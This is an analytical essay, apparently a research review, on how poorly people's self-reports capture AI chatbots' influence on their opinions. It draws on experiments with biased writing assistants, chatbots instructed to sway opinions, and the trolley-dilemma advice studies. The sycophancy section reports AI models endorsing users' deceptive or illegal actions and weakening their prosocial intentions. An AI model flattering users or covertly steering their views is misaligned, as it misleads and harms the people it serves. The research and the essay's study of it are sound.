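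Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67% said so of the other participants. This gap is a third-person effect, and it is consistent with 79% rating themselves more ethical than the others. Like any self–other gap, though, it doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

The 80% who said they would have made the same judgement without the advice could be right. In the bridge version with ChatGPT's advice, the two groups differed by 38 points, so at least 38% of people must be willing to give whichever answer the advice recommends. One of the two recommendations matches what such a person would have said on her own, and the other changes her answer. If half the people get each recommendation, the advice must have changed at least 19% of the judgements. Across the whole experiment, 20% of participants said they would have judged differently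 without it. The comparison is rough, because the 20% covers both dilemmas and both sources, but it doesn't prove that too few people admitted to being influenced.

The better evidence is in what those people said they would have judged without the advice. The question had only two answers, so Krügel and colleagues could work out a "without advice" judgement for every participant, including those who said only that they would have judged differently. The advice was assigned at random, so if people could subtract its influence, these judgements should have been the same on average whichever advice they had read. But the judgements followed the advice, in both dilemmas and with both sources (*p* < 0.01 or lower in each of the four comparisons).

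This can happen even when enough people admit to being influenced, as a hypothetical example based on the bridge version's 63% and 25% shows. If a random fifth of each group said they would have judged differently without advice, the "without advice" figures would be about 58% and 35%. The gap should fall from 38 points to zero, but it would fall only to 23 because many of the people admitting influence would not be the ones the advice had influenced, even though the number admitting it was right.

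This test is stronger than the comparison of 80% with 67% because it doesn't depend on any assumption about whether other people are easier to sway. It also avoids comparing an attitude scale with an influence scale, and it works without a control group. It does require two groups that are alike apart from the advice.

Krügel and colleagues put that at risk by dropping 59% of their participants and analysing only the 767 who could later identify both the source of the advice and what it recommended. The rule makes sense because someone who didn't read the advice couldn't be influenced by it. But people answered these questions after they had read the advice and judged the dilemma, and either could have affected who passed.

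Suppose people remember advice better when they agree with it, but the advice changes nobody's mind. In each of two groups of 100, 40 people think it right to push the stranger. Everyone who agrees with the advice they read passes the check, and half of the others do. In the group advised to push, 40 supporters and 30 opponents remain, so 57% are in favour. In the group advised not to, 20 supporters and 60 opponents remain, so 25% are in favour. The advice would appear to have had a large effect. The groups' "without advice" answers would also differ, even though everyone was telling the truth. Analysing all 1,851 people, including those who failed the check, would be a better test.

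The same team's follow-up is somewhat reassuring. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used only the bridge version and removed the argument from half of the answers, leaving a bare recommendation. They applied the same checks, and 1,269 people passed.

| Advice | Source | Approve of pushing after advice to push | Approve of pushing after advice not to | Difference |
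|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with argument | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| First experiment, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Follow-up, with argument | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Follow-up, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Follow-up, without argument | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| Follow-up, without argument | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

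Of the people who passed, 681 had read advice to push and 588 had read advice not to. If disagreeing with the advice made people fail the check, we would expect the second group to be larger, because most people are against pushing. Assuming the groups started at about the same size, this counts against the simplest version of the worry, though not against every kind of selection.

In the follow-up, people's opinion of the advice also had little to do with its effect. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but the argument made no detectable difference to how many followed it. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people follow the advice first and find it plausible afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible than people who followed identical advice from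 the moral advisor. This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, and the people willing to follow a chatbot may differ from those willing to follow a moral advisor. The follow-up did not repeat the question about what people would have judged without advice, so the most interesting result of the first experiment still comes only from those 767 people.

### Opinionated writing assistants

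Unlike a moral advisor, autocomplete looks like a typing aid, and people may not think of it as a source of opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

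In a survey after the task, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. On the standardised scale, the favourable assistant moved opinions by a *d* of 0.22 and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small, but they came from a few minutes of writing. The researchers delayed the main question to make its link to the writing task less obvious, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. This makes it unlikely that the results come from a demand effect, in which people change their answers to suit what they think the researchers want.

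Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" people's thinking and argument. About 34% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said it had, compared with about 20% of those who didn't. They conclude that people were often unaware of the influence. That may be right, but a rise from 35% to 45% could come from one person in ten changing their answer, in which case the other nine could correctly deny being influenced. When the average effect is small, we should expect few people to report being influenced, whether or not their reports are accurate.

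The paper's account of its methods includes a more telling result. At the end of the study, people reported what they had thought about social media before taking part. They had been assigned to groups at random, so the groups' recollections should have matched, but the assistants had shifted them by 14% of a standard deviation. If that figure compares an assistant with the control group, as the 0.22 and 0.19 do, people's recollections left out about two-thirds of the change in their opinions. The students who read about spanking also remembered their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been.

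Most people also failed to see that the suggestions were one-sided. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. This is roughly what we would expect if people take their own view as accurate. Doing so would also make it hard for them to spot sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But the researchers sorted people by their recollected opinions, which the assistant had already shifted, so some of those who shared its opinion may have acquired it during the task.

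Several of the same researchers ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) again found that people's opinions moved towards the assistant's position, while most were unaware of its bias and influence. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools in the first experiment. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point more favourable to it, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided.

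Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less. New information therefore can't fully explain the effect, and something about writing alongside the suggestions must have added to it. Among people who wrote with the suggestions, even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words showed the shift. People who refuse every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more than average to begin with, which would tend to hide a shift in that group rather than create one.

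Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. The size of the effect makes it less likely that they were all right. If only a minority shifted, their average shift must have been about a point or more, on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. A few people may have changed their minds that much during one short essay, but it seems more likely that a larger group shifted and many of them didn't notice. Reporting the shift separately for people who denied being influenced could help check this, although those people may have differed from the others before they started.

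In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they didn't need anyone to recall them. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's did not.

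### Knowing about the bias

In that second experiment, the researchers also warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Similarly, students in Pronin's Stanford study read a description of a bias they had just shown and mostly denied having shown it. An experiment of this size, spread over four topics, could miss a modest benefit from warnings. But the researchers had expected a warning to help, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that it will.

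People who work out for themselves that a chatbot is biased might do better than people who only hear about it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) with 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Each person talked to a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants asked about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could change the budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

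The chatbots moved people in both parties. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Opinions on the obscure topics also moved, though not in every group. For example, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one on topics that liberals usually support, because the neutral one had already moved people toward the liberal position.

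Fisher and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot was biased, and 54% of those who had used a biased one said it probably or definitely was. Their views had shifted about as much as everyone else's in that group. This is only weak evidence that spotting the bias gave no protection, because only about 50 people in each party spotted it, and Fisher and colleagues warn that the analysis may have been too small to find a difference. They also point out that people answered after the conversation. Resisting the chatbot's arguments might have made someone more likely to call it biased.

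The 54% is also hard to interpret because the scale had two answers for "yes" and two for "no", so people who were guessing would have been right about half the time. To know how many recognised the bias, we would need to know how many people in the neutral group also said "yes", but Fisher and colleagues left those answers out of this analysis. If the "spotters" were largely guessing, we would expect them to be as easy to sway as everyone else.

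People can also recognise that a chatbot is biased without recognising that it has changed their minds. A Democrat could correctly call the chatbot conservative, cut education funding anyway, and believe she had done so on the merits.

### Which influence people notice

People may notice some kinds of influence more easily than others. If so, self-reports would be misleading about both how much AI systems had affected people and which system had affected them most.

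In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 120 people watch moving dots and estimate what percentage of them were moving to the right. After 30 rounds alone, everyone did 30 rounds with each of three algorithms, in varying order. One always gave the correct answer. Another gave answers that were too high by 25 percentage points on average. The third was wrong by about as much, but in no consistent direction. People gave their own estimates before they saw the algorithm's, so any change in their estimates had to come from what they had picked up in earlier rounds.

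People's estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high with the biased algorithm, while their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. At the end, they rated how much each algorithm had influenced their responses, from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm as more influential (*d* = 0.57), but Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had influenced them equally.

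That equality is hard to establish, because an increase in bias and a reduction in error are different things. Glickman and Sharot tried to put them on a common scale in two ways. First, they compared each person's change under one algorithm with the same person's changes under the other two. This shows how much an algorithm stood out, but not how big its effect was. Second, they divided each change by the person's starting level, which gives unstable results because the average starting bias was close to zero. They found no difference with either method, but the second had such a wide confidence interval that it could easily have missed a large difference.

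People may also have understood the question differently. In every round, they decided how much weight to give the algorithm's answer in a joint answer. Anyone who gave the accurate algorithm more weight could reasonably say it had influenced their responses more.

Comparing the two bad algorithms avoids the first of these problems, because it uses the same measure for both. The biased algorithm pushed people's estimates to the right significantly more than the noisy one did. People's ratings of the two algorithms' influence differed only slightly, and that difference could have been due to chance. It seems that people knew which algorithm was worth listening to but had little sense of which one had pushed them in a particular direction. In an evaluation, users could therefore report which system they found helpful and still fail to identify the one that had skewed their judgement.

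*First Impressions* (2026) examines a similar mismatch between sources of information. People saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and ranked how important each had been to them. They put the AI summary first in 15.6% of cases, although it had the larger influence in about 27 to 28%. When they got the order wrong, they usually ranked the reviews first even though the summary had influenced them more. A ranking only compares one source with the other, however, so they may not have underrated the summaries in absolute terms.

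Felt influence can also rise when actual influence does. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people made decisions with an AI system that either did or did not tailor its advice to their situation. Tailoring changed their decisions and raised their average rating of how strongly the AI had affected them from 4.46 to 5.20 (*d* = 0.41). This is an exception to the idea that people are blind to influence from AI, though it doesn't show that they judged the size of the effect correctly.

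Tailoring had no detectable effect on any of the seven other ratings of the AI in the same experiment, which included likeability, trust and the quality of its responses. If the researchers had asked only what people thought of the AI, they would have missed a change that people could report when asked directly.

That is a problem for a striking recent claim of unnoticed influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and others with one that kept to neutral subjects. The first chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who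 returned two weeks later, initially high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and to 6.8 at follow-up. The neutral conversations produced no reliable change.

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this out as the explanation. Their evidence that people were unaware of the influence is weaker. They infer it from people rating both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and they never asked directly whether either one had changed anyone's judgement. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, similar ratings also didn't change, even though people reported more influence. Participants in Hong Kong might therefore have said that the first chatbot had changed their minds if anyone had asked.

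Even a direct question can confuse whether the AI influenced a decision with whether the decision was still the person's own. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) includes interviews with people who were shown an AI model's reasoning when they faced moral questions. They treated the reasoning as a guide, and one said it would have been harder to choose without it, yet they still felt that the decision was theirs. Both can be true, just as people who follow a doctor's advice still make their own decisions. An evaluator who asks "Was this your own decision?" will therefore get a "yes" from many people who would readily admit that the AI had helped them reach it.

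### When people expect AI to affect them more

So far, the pattern looks like the third-person effect, or at least the half of it that concerns oneself. But a national US survey of 1,004 people found a first-person effect for ChatGPT's positive influence. Respondents expected to benefit from it more than others would (Myojung Chung, Nuri Kim and colleagues, 2025, *I see a double-edged sword*).

The survey result is consistent with Krügel's. The survey asked about benefits in general, whereas Krügel and colleagues asked whether a particular piece of advice had changed a particular judgement. Someone who believes she uses ChatGPT better than other people could give both answers, because she would expect to learn more from it and fall for less. The survey found signs of this belief, since people rated themselves as more capable than others of using ChatGPT critically, ethically and efficiently.

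Some of them may well be more capable. But the gap between how people rated their own ability and how they rated other people's depended on how much they thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they knew when tested. Fisher and colleagues found weak evidence that confidence has some basis. Democrats who rated their knowledge of AI as above average changed their views less on one set of topics, though most other comparisons showed no clear difference.

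Being useful isn't enough to produce a first-person effect. Liu and Hancock (2024), in *Social robots are good for me, but better for other people*, asked 816 Americans about robots designed to interact with people, for example as companions. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the robots' usefulness at 3.01 for themselves and 3.56 for others, and a second survey found a gap of similar size. Liu and Hancock also cite a 2022 survey in which Americans expected AI to benefit most Americans more than themselves. In earlier interviews, older people said the robots would be great for children, and an eleven-year-old said they would be more helpful for older people.

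Together with the research on advertising, these results suggest when to expect each pattern. A third-person effect is likely when a question makes the influence sound like a weakness, such as whether a chatbot swayed someone's vote or moral judgement. A first-person effect is likely when the question makes the influence sound like an achievement, such as learning something or using a tool well, if people see a use for the tool in their own lives. If they don't, they will probably expect others to benefit more. None of these studies varied the wording of the question while keeping the AI system the same, so this remains a prediction.

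This prediction would be easy to test. Researchers could give participants the same conversation with a chatbot about the congestion charge and use a control group to measure how much it changes their views. Half the participants would then rate how much the chatbot had *helped* them and other people to form an opinion. The other half would rate how much it had *swayed* them and other people. If the first group reported more influence on themselves than on others, and the second group reported the opposite, the difference would have to come from the wording, because the conversation had changed both groups' views by the same amount on average.

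## Decide which self-report questions can be trusted

People often misjudge how much a chatbot influenced them, but they can say what their opinion is without knowing where it came from, so an evaluator can ask about the opinion instead. The woman in the congestion charge example can accurately rate her support at 55 out of 100 and still be wrong when she tells her friend that the chatbot only gave her some facts, because that is a claim about what caused her attitude.

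So the bias undermines questions that make people work out how a message affected them, but not self-report in general. Studies of AI persuasion use five main kinds of question: what people think about an issue, whether the AI changed their minds, what they would have thought without it, how persuasive its messages seem, and whether the AI seemed fair, objective or trustworthy. The second and third depend heavily on self-knowledge. The last two don't, but even accurate answers to them may not show whether the AI influenced anyone.

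### Attitudes compared between random groups

Suppose researchers repeat the comparison between a conversation about the congestion charge and one about cooking. With perfectly accurate answers, the chatbot group would average 62 and the control group 55, so the actual influence is 7 points. Now suppose that everyone understates their support by 3 points, perhaps because they don't like to sound keen on a new charge. The averages fall to 59 and 52, but the difference stays the same:

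(62 − 3) − (55 − 3) = 7

This works even if people make different errors. One person might understate her support by 10 points and another overstate his by 4. Apart from chance differences, random assignment gives both groups the same average error, which cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average answer from the other's. But varied errors spread the answers more widely, so researchers need more participants to detect the same effect.

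Some errors only partly cancel. If people avoid high numbers and report 80% of the support they feel, the averages become 49.6 and 44, and the difference shrinks to 5.6. But the spread of the answers shrinks in the same proportion, so Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the spread, doesn't change. The end of the scale is a harder problem, because someone who already answers 100 can't show that a chatbot has increased her support.

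The cancellation fails when the conversation changes how people report their attitudes. If the chatbot group understates its support by 3 points and the control group by only 1, the averages are 59 and 54, and the researchers measure 5 points of influence when the true figure is 7. In general:

measured difference = actual influence + (average error in the chatbot group − average error in the control group)

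In this example the errors are −3 and −1, so the result is 2 points too low. The bias always equals how much the conversation changed people's reporting error. It can also make an effect appear when there was none. If a chatbot persuaded nobody but its users overstated their support by 7 points to please the researchers, the result would look the same as 7 points of real influence.

### When the conversation changes how people report

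One way this can happen is through a demand effect. People who have just heard a chatbot praise the congestion charge may overstate their support because they guess that the researchers hope to see more of it. Others may understate theirs because they resent the sales pitch. Researchers can make their aim harder to guess by asking about the charge among several other subjects, or in a second survey some days later that doesn't mention the chatbot. At the end, they can ask people what they thought the study was about.

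Researchers can also measure how much people change their answers to please them. Before the conversation, they tell a random half of each group that they expect support to rise, and tell the other half nothing. If this hint raises reported support by 1 point, a demand effect is unlikely to explain a 7-point difference. If the hint raises it by 6 points, a demand effect could explain most of that difference.

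*Annie, Are You Okay?*, the experiment discussed earlier for its ratings of felt influence, shows both the strength of attitude questions and this weakness. In it, 240 people with stock market experience ranked three companies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each. They then talked to an AI that argued for its own ranking, and answered again. Every participant talked to the AI, so there was no ordinary control group. But the researchers had rotated the AI's ranking through all six possible orders, regardless of what participants thought. If the AI had no influence, the average gap between ratings of its first and last choices should not have changed, but it shifted by about 27 points in favor of the first choice.

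That figure doesn't depend on people judging their own gullibility. But the conversation was still on the screen when they answered the second time, so some may have moved towards the AI's ranking out of politeness, or because they assumed it was the correct answer. They were told in the instructions that keeping and changing their answers were equally acceptable, which probably reduced the pressure, but we can't tell how much remained.

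A conversation may also change what the numbers on a scale mean to people. Suppose the chatbot mentions a city that has closed its whole centre to cars. A resident who used to consider herself a strong supporter of the charge may now consider herself a moderate one and mark 55 instead of 65, though she would still vote the same way. Concrete questions, such as how she would vote tomorrow or the highest daily charge she would accept, are less prone to this problem. Researchers can also describe an invented resident with fixed opinions and ask both groups to place him on the scale. If the chatbot group places him 5 points lower than the control group does, its use of the scale has probably shifted by about that much.

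Earlier answers can also distort later ones. If people rate their support just before the conversation, some will repeat that number afterwards to look consistent. This does little harm in the control group, whose opinions haven't moved, but it hides real change in the chatbot group. Researchers can take the first rating weeks in advance, or take it from only a random half of the participants and check whether the chatbot's effect looks larger in the other half.

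Finally, the comparison has to include everyone who started the study. People who dislike the chatbot's arguments may leave halfway through, and excluding them could create a false effect, just as dropping participants could in the trolley experiment. Researchers should follow up with the people who leave and report how many left each group.

None of these checks is perfect, but each addresses a specific way the comparison could go wrong. They are also easier to pass when the measured effect is larger, because the change in reporting would have to be larger to explain it.

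### "Did this change your mind?"

Pollsters often ask people directly whether something changed their mind, which seems to remove the need for a control group. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. Before a Senate election in Alabama, for example, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against underage women made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, and 29% said "more likely".

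Graham and Coppock think that most of these voters used a question about change to say they supported Moore anyway. Survey researchers call it response substitution when people answer a different question from the one asked.

To test the idea, Graham and Coppock gave randomly chosen people information that few of them were likely to know. One item was that a Democratic colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, of sexual harassment. Among people who answered the usual kind of question about the accusation, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support Cornish, and 57% of Republicans said it made no difference.

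In the experiment, Democrats who read about the accusation supported Cornish about as much as Democrats who didn't (the difference was 0.02 on a seven-point scale), presumably because they had little support to withdraw. Among Republicans, reading about it lowered support for him by 2.01 points. When asked the same question, Democrats had reported an influence that the experiment couldn't find, and most Republicans had missed a large one.

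Graham and Coppock compared answers to the question with the results of experiments on ten pieces of information, counting Democrats and Republicans separately. In 12 of the 20 comparisons, the answers pointed in the wrong direction, which is about as accurate as tossing a coin. This is a harsh test when the real effect is close to zero, because the direction of the experimental result may then be due to chance. Eight of the ten experiments also came from a survey of only 417 people. Even so, the question is hard to defend on this evidence.

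Letting people state their opinion first helped a little, cutting the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. But 63% of Democrats still said the accusation had put them off Cornish, according to *Errata*, a note that corrects several of the paper's figures.

People reported too much influence here, whereas the studies of AI users mostly found them reporting too little. In both cases, people's answers depend on something other than how far their views moved. When the question is about a disliked politician, there is something they want to say, and they may play down a chatbot's influence because they want to sound independent.

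Chatbot users could easily make the same substitution as the Democrats. Someone who favoured the congestion charge all along may say the conversation made her more supportive when she means only that she supports it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who shared the writing assistant's opinion were more likely than others to say it had inspired or changed their thinking. That difference may partly reflect influence and partly mere agreement.

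*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) relied on a question of this kind. In the study, 770 Italians had four weekly conversations with one of four AI models about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. After each one, they rated how much it had changed their views. Those who trusted AI more, and those with more agreeable personalities, reported more change.

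Agreeable people may well be easier to persuade, but they may also be more willing to tell a researcher that the conversation made a difference. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so there was no control group to separate these explanations. The title makes a claim about whom AI can persuade, but the evidence only shows who said they were persuaded.

Direct questions may still help compare two systems, because equal errors cancel in reports of influence too. Even unequal errors can leave the ranking correct. Suppose people notice only a quarter of the change in their views, roughly as the students who read about spanking did. A chatbot that moves people by 8 points would then get an average rating of 2, and one that moves them by 4 points would get a 1. Both ratings are far too low, but they rank the chatbots correctly.

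In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, self-reports may have put two versions of an AI in the right order of influence. When the AI tailored its arguments to people's circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking of the companies, compared with 35.0% when it didn't, and the first group also felt more influenced. But self-reports will put two systems in the wrong order if people notice much less of one system's influence than of the other's. The experiment with moving dots, in which people could hardly tell which algorithm had skewed their estimates, suggests that this can happen.

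### Counterfactual questions

Graham and Coppock recommend replacing the change question with two questions. People first state their current opinion, then say how they would have answered if they hadn't known the information. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives each person's estimate of the effect. Each step is simpler than working out a change all at once, and people can express their opinion before they start comparing.

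These counterfactual questions did much better, with estimates that pointed in the wrong direction in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. The comparison favored them somewhat, because they reused answers from the benchmark experiment, and chance fluctuations in those answers could make the two agree. Graham and Coppock originally wrote that in all three failures, neither estimate could be distinguished from zero. *Errata* reduces that to two. In the third, Democrats believed that the accusation had lowered their support for Cornish by about half a point, but the experiment found no effect.

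Even when people get the direction of an effect right, they can misjudge its size. Republicans believed that the accusation had lowered their support for Cornish by 1.07 points, about half the drop measured in the experiment. Across the 20 comparisons, the counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in six. Graham and Coppock acknowledge that the format measures what people believe about an effect, and that the belief may be wrong.

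In the trolley experiment, people's "without advice" judgements still followed the advice they had read. This counts only partly against Graham and Coppock's proposal, because Krügel and colleagues inferred those judgements from a question with two answers. Graham and Coppock would have had people state them separately, which might have helped.

But their own results give little reason to expect a solution. The figure of 1.07 for Republicans combines two tasks. People who had read about the accusation imagined not knowing about it, while people who hadn't read about it were told about it and then gave their opinion again. Someone who has already talked to a chatbot can do only the first task, and the research on misremembered attitudes suggests she will imagine an opinion too close to her current one.

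Donald Trump's felony conviction in May 2024 provided a test outside the laboratory, because a YouGov panel interviewed the same people before and after the verdict. When asked the counterfactual questions before the verdict, about 10% of his supporters said they would not vote for him if he was found guilty. Afterward, 60.5% of those who had supported him before the verdict said the conviction made them much more likely to vote for him. But the verdict had no detectable effect on his supporters' voting intentions, even among those who had said they would abandon him.

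Those people had been wavering for months and may have used the counterfactual questions to say that their support was weak. If so, splitting the question in two doesn't fully prevent response substitution. But they were predicting their reaction to a future event, while a chatbot user would be looking back on a conversation. Their voting intentions before the verdict may also have been affected because they suspected the court would convict him, though the result was the same among people who didn't expect a conviction.

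In a chatbot study, for example, the chatbot group might average 62 and the control group 55. When people in the chatbot group are asked how they would have answered without the conversation, their answers might average 60. Their estimate implies that the chatbot moved them 2 points, when it actually moved them 7, because they wrongly include the other 5 in what they would have thought anyway. An evaluator without a control group would see only the 2-point estimate, and couldn't distinguish it from an accurate report of a small effect.

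Counterfactual questions make sense when an event has already reached everyone, leaving no control group. Researchers who study a chatbot can usually create one by having some people talk to it about an unrelated topic, such as cooking. They have little reason to rely on people's guesses about what they would have thought without the persuasive conversation, and they shouldn't be reassured if those guesses imply that it had no effect.

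### Perceived message effectiveness

Advertisers and health campaigners often test messages by asking people how persuasive they find them. An evaluator could test a chatbot's arguments the same way, quickly and cheaply. These ratings of perceived message effectiveness are used in place of measuring change directly, so their value depends on whether higher-rated messages persuade people more.

Dillard, Weber and Vail seemed to find that people's ratings of a message's effectiveness track its actual effects. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes, after correcting for imprecise measurement. Dillard and his colleagues concluded that the ratings are valuable for developing campaigns, especially when researchers can't easily measure actual effects.

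In 2018, Daniel O'Keefe collected 151 cases in which researchers had tested two messages for both perceived and actual effectiveness. The message rated more effective actually worked better in 58% of cases, which is not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Both findings can be true, because the correlation compares people and O'Keefe's count compares messages. Suppose three people discuss the congestion charge with a warm chatbot and three others discuss it with a blunt one. Each person then rates, from 0 to 10, first how persuasive the chatbot was and then how much they support the charge.

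| Chatbot | Persuasiveness ratings | Support afterwards | Average rating | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Blunt | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 |

Across the six people, the correlation between the rating and support is 0.83, far higher than Dillard and his colleagues found. Yet the chatbot with the higher average rating is the less persuasive one. A correlation across individuals doesn't show which group has the higher average, so it can't show that the ratings can be used to identify the more persuasive message.

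People's prior opinions alone could produce the correlation. Someone who already supports the charge is likely to find arguments for it convincing and to support it afterwards, even if the arguments had no effect. There is some evidence that finding a message convincing helps to persuade people. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two surveys about messages that use fear, and the answers fitted that explanation better than the reverse. Even if that is right, the message with the highest average rating may not be the one that persuades people most.

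In a small experiment with AI, people's ratings of persuasiveness matched their attitude change in one comparison but may have been misleading in another. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people hold four conversations in virtual reality with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the headset secretly or openly passed the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size so it could adapt its tone. While this was secret, people rated the adaptive chatbot as more persuasive, by 3.75 to 2.33 on a seven-point scale. Across the whole study, their attitudes also moved an extra 0.57 points towards the adaptive chatbot's position, so perceived and actual effectiveness agreed in this comparison.

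Halfway through, Wei and colleagues told everyone that the chatbot could read these signals. Persuasiveness ratings were lower from then on, but people's attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. An evaluator who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that disclosure protected people. The disclosure always came at the same point, so the ratings may have fallen for another reason, such as boredom. The sample of 24 people was also too small to rule out a modest change in how far attitudes moved. Still, the result illustrates how information about a system could change people's ratings of its persuasiveness without changing its effect on them.

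Research summaries can hide this problem by combining different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants, and found practically no difference on average (0.02 on a scale like Cohen's *d*). But one comparison counted how often people followed advice in a quiz, another measured people's intentions, and most of the rest measured attitudes or policy support. Two, both about vaccination messages, used perceived message effectiveness.

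Hölbling and colleagues preferred outcomes close to actual changes in belief or behaviour, and accepted perceived effectiveness only where a study offered nothing better. The two comparisons that used perceived effectiveness cover just 1,245 of the participants, so leaving them out might change little. But the results varied a great deal between studies, and when the researchers looked for reasons, they examined the AI model, the form of the conversation and the subject, but not the kind of outcome. The average is imperfect evidence that AI and humans change minds equally well, because it partly measures how convincing their messages seemed.

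Evaluators who can't observe behaviour can show each message to a random group and compare the groups' attitudes, which is better than asking people how persuasive a message is. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that messages' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This supports using attitudes to find out which of two chatbots is more persuasive, but a 7-point change in attitude may not lead to an equally large change in behaviour.

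### Ratings of the AI

People can rate an AI as fair, intelligent or trustworthy without knowing anything about their own minds. If researchers compare these ratings between randomly assigned groups, the biases that the groups share cancel out, and researchers learn how a design affects people's opinion of the AI. But a good opinion isn't evidence that the AI behaved fairly or that it didn't steer anyone.

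In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their relationships.

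An earlier version of the work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Their ratings rose along with an effect that most people wouldn't want an AI to have on them. A developer who chose models by user ratings would tend to choose the more sycophantic one.

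Asking users whether the AI was objective probably wouldn't solve this, because Jakesch and colleagues found that people rarely notice bias in an AI that agrees with them. To judge objectivity, evaluators need to compare what a chatbot tells people on different sides of a dispute, which no single user can see.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tailoring made the AI more influential but hardly changed how people rated it. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than about a third of a standard deviation, so it may have missed smaller ones, such as people liking the tailored AI slightly less.

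Within the experiment, some ratings were higher where influence was lower. People whose first ranking differed most from the AI's moved furthest towards it, partly because they had the most room to move, yet they were less inclined to say that its ranking was right. Participants who described themselves as advanced or expert investors rated the AI as more ethical and sincere than less experienced people did (5.46 against 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 7), but they moved towards its ranking less. The difference in movement could be due to chance, and both patterns are only correlations. Still, across these results and the sycophancy study, ratings have risen, stayed level and fallen as influence increased, so an evaluator can't infer from a rating how much the AI influenced someone.

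| Question | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| "How much do you support this now?", compared between random groups | The average actual influence, if the conversation didn't change how people report their attitudes | Which individuals moved, or whether the AI persuaded them fairly |
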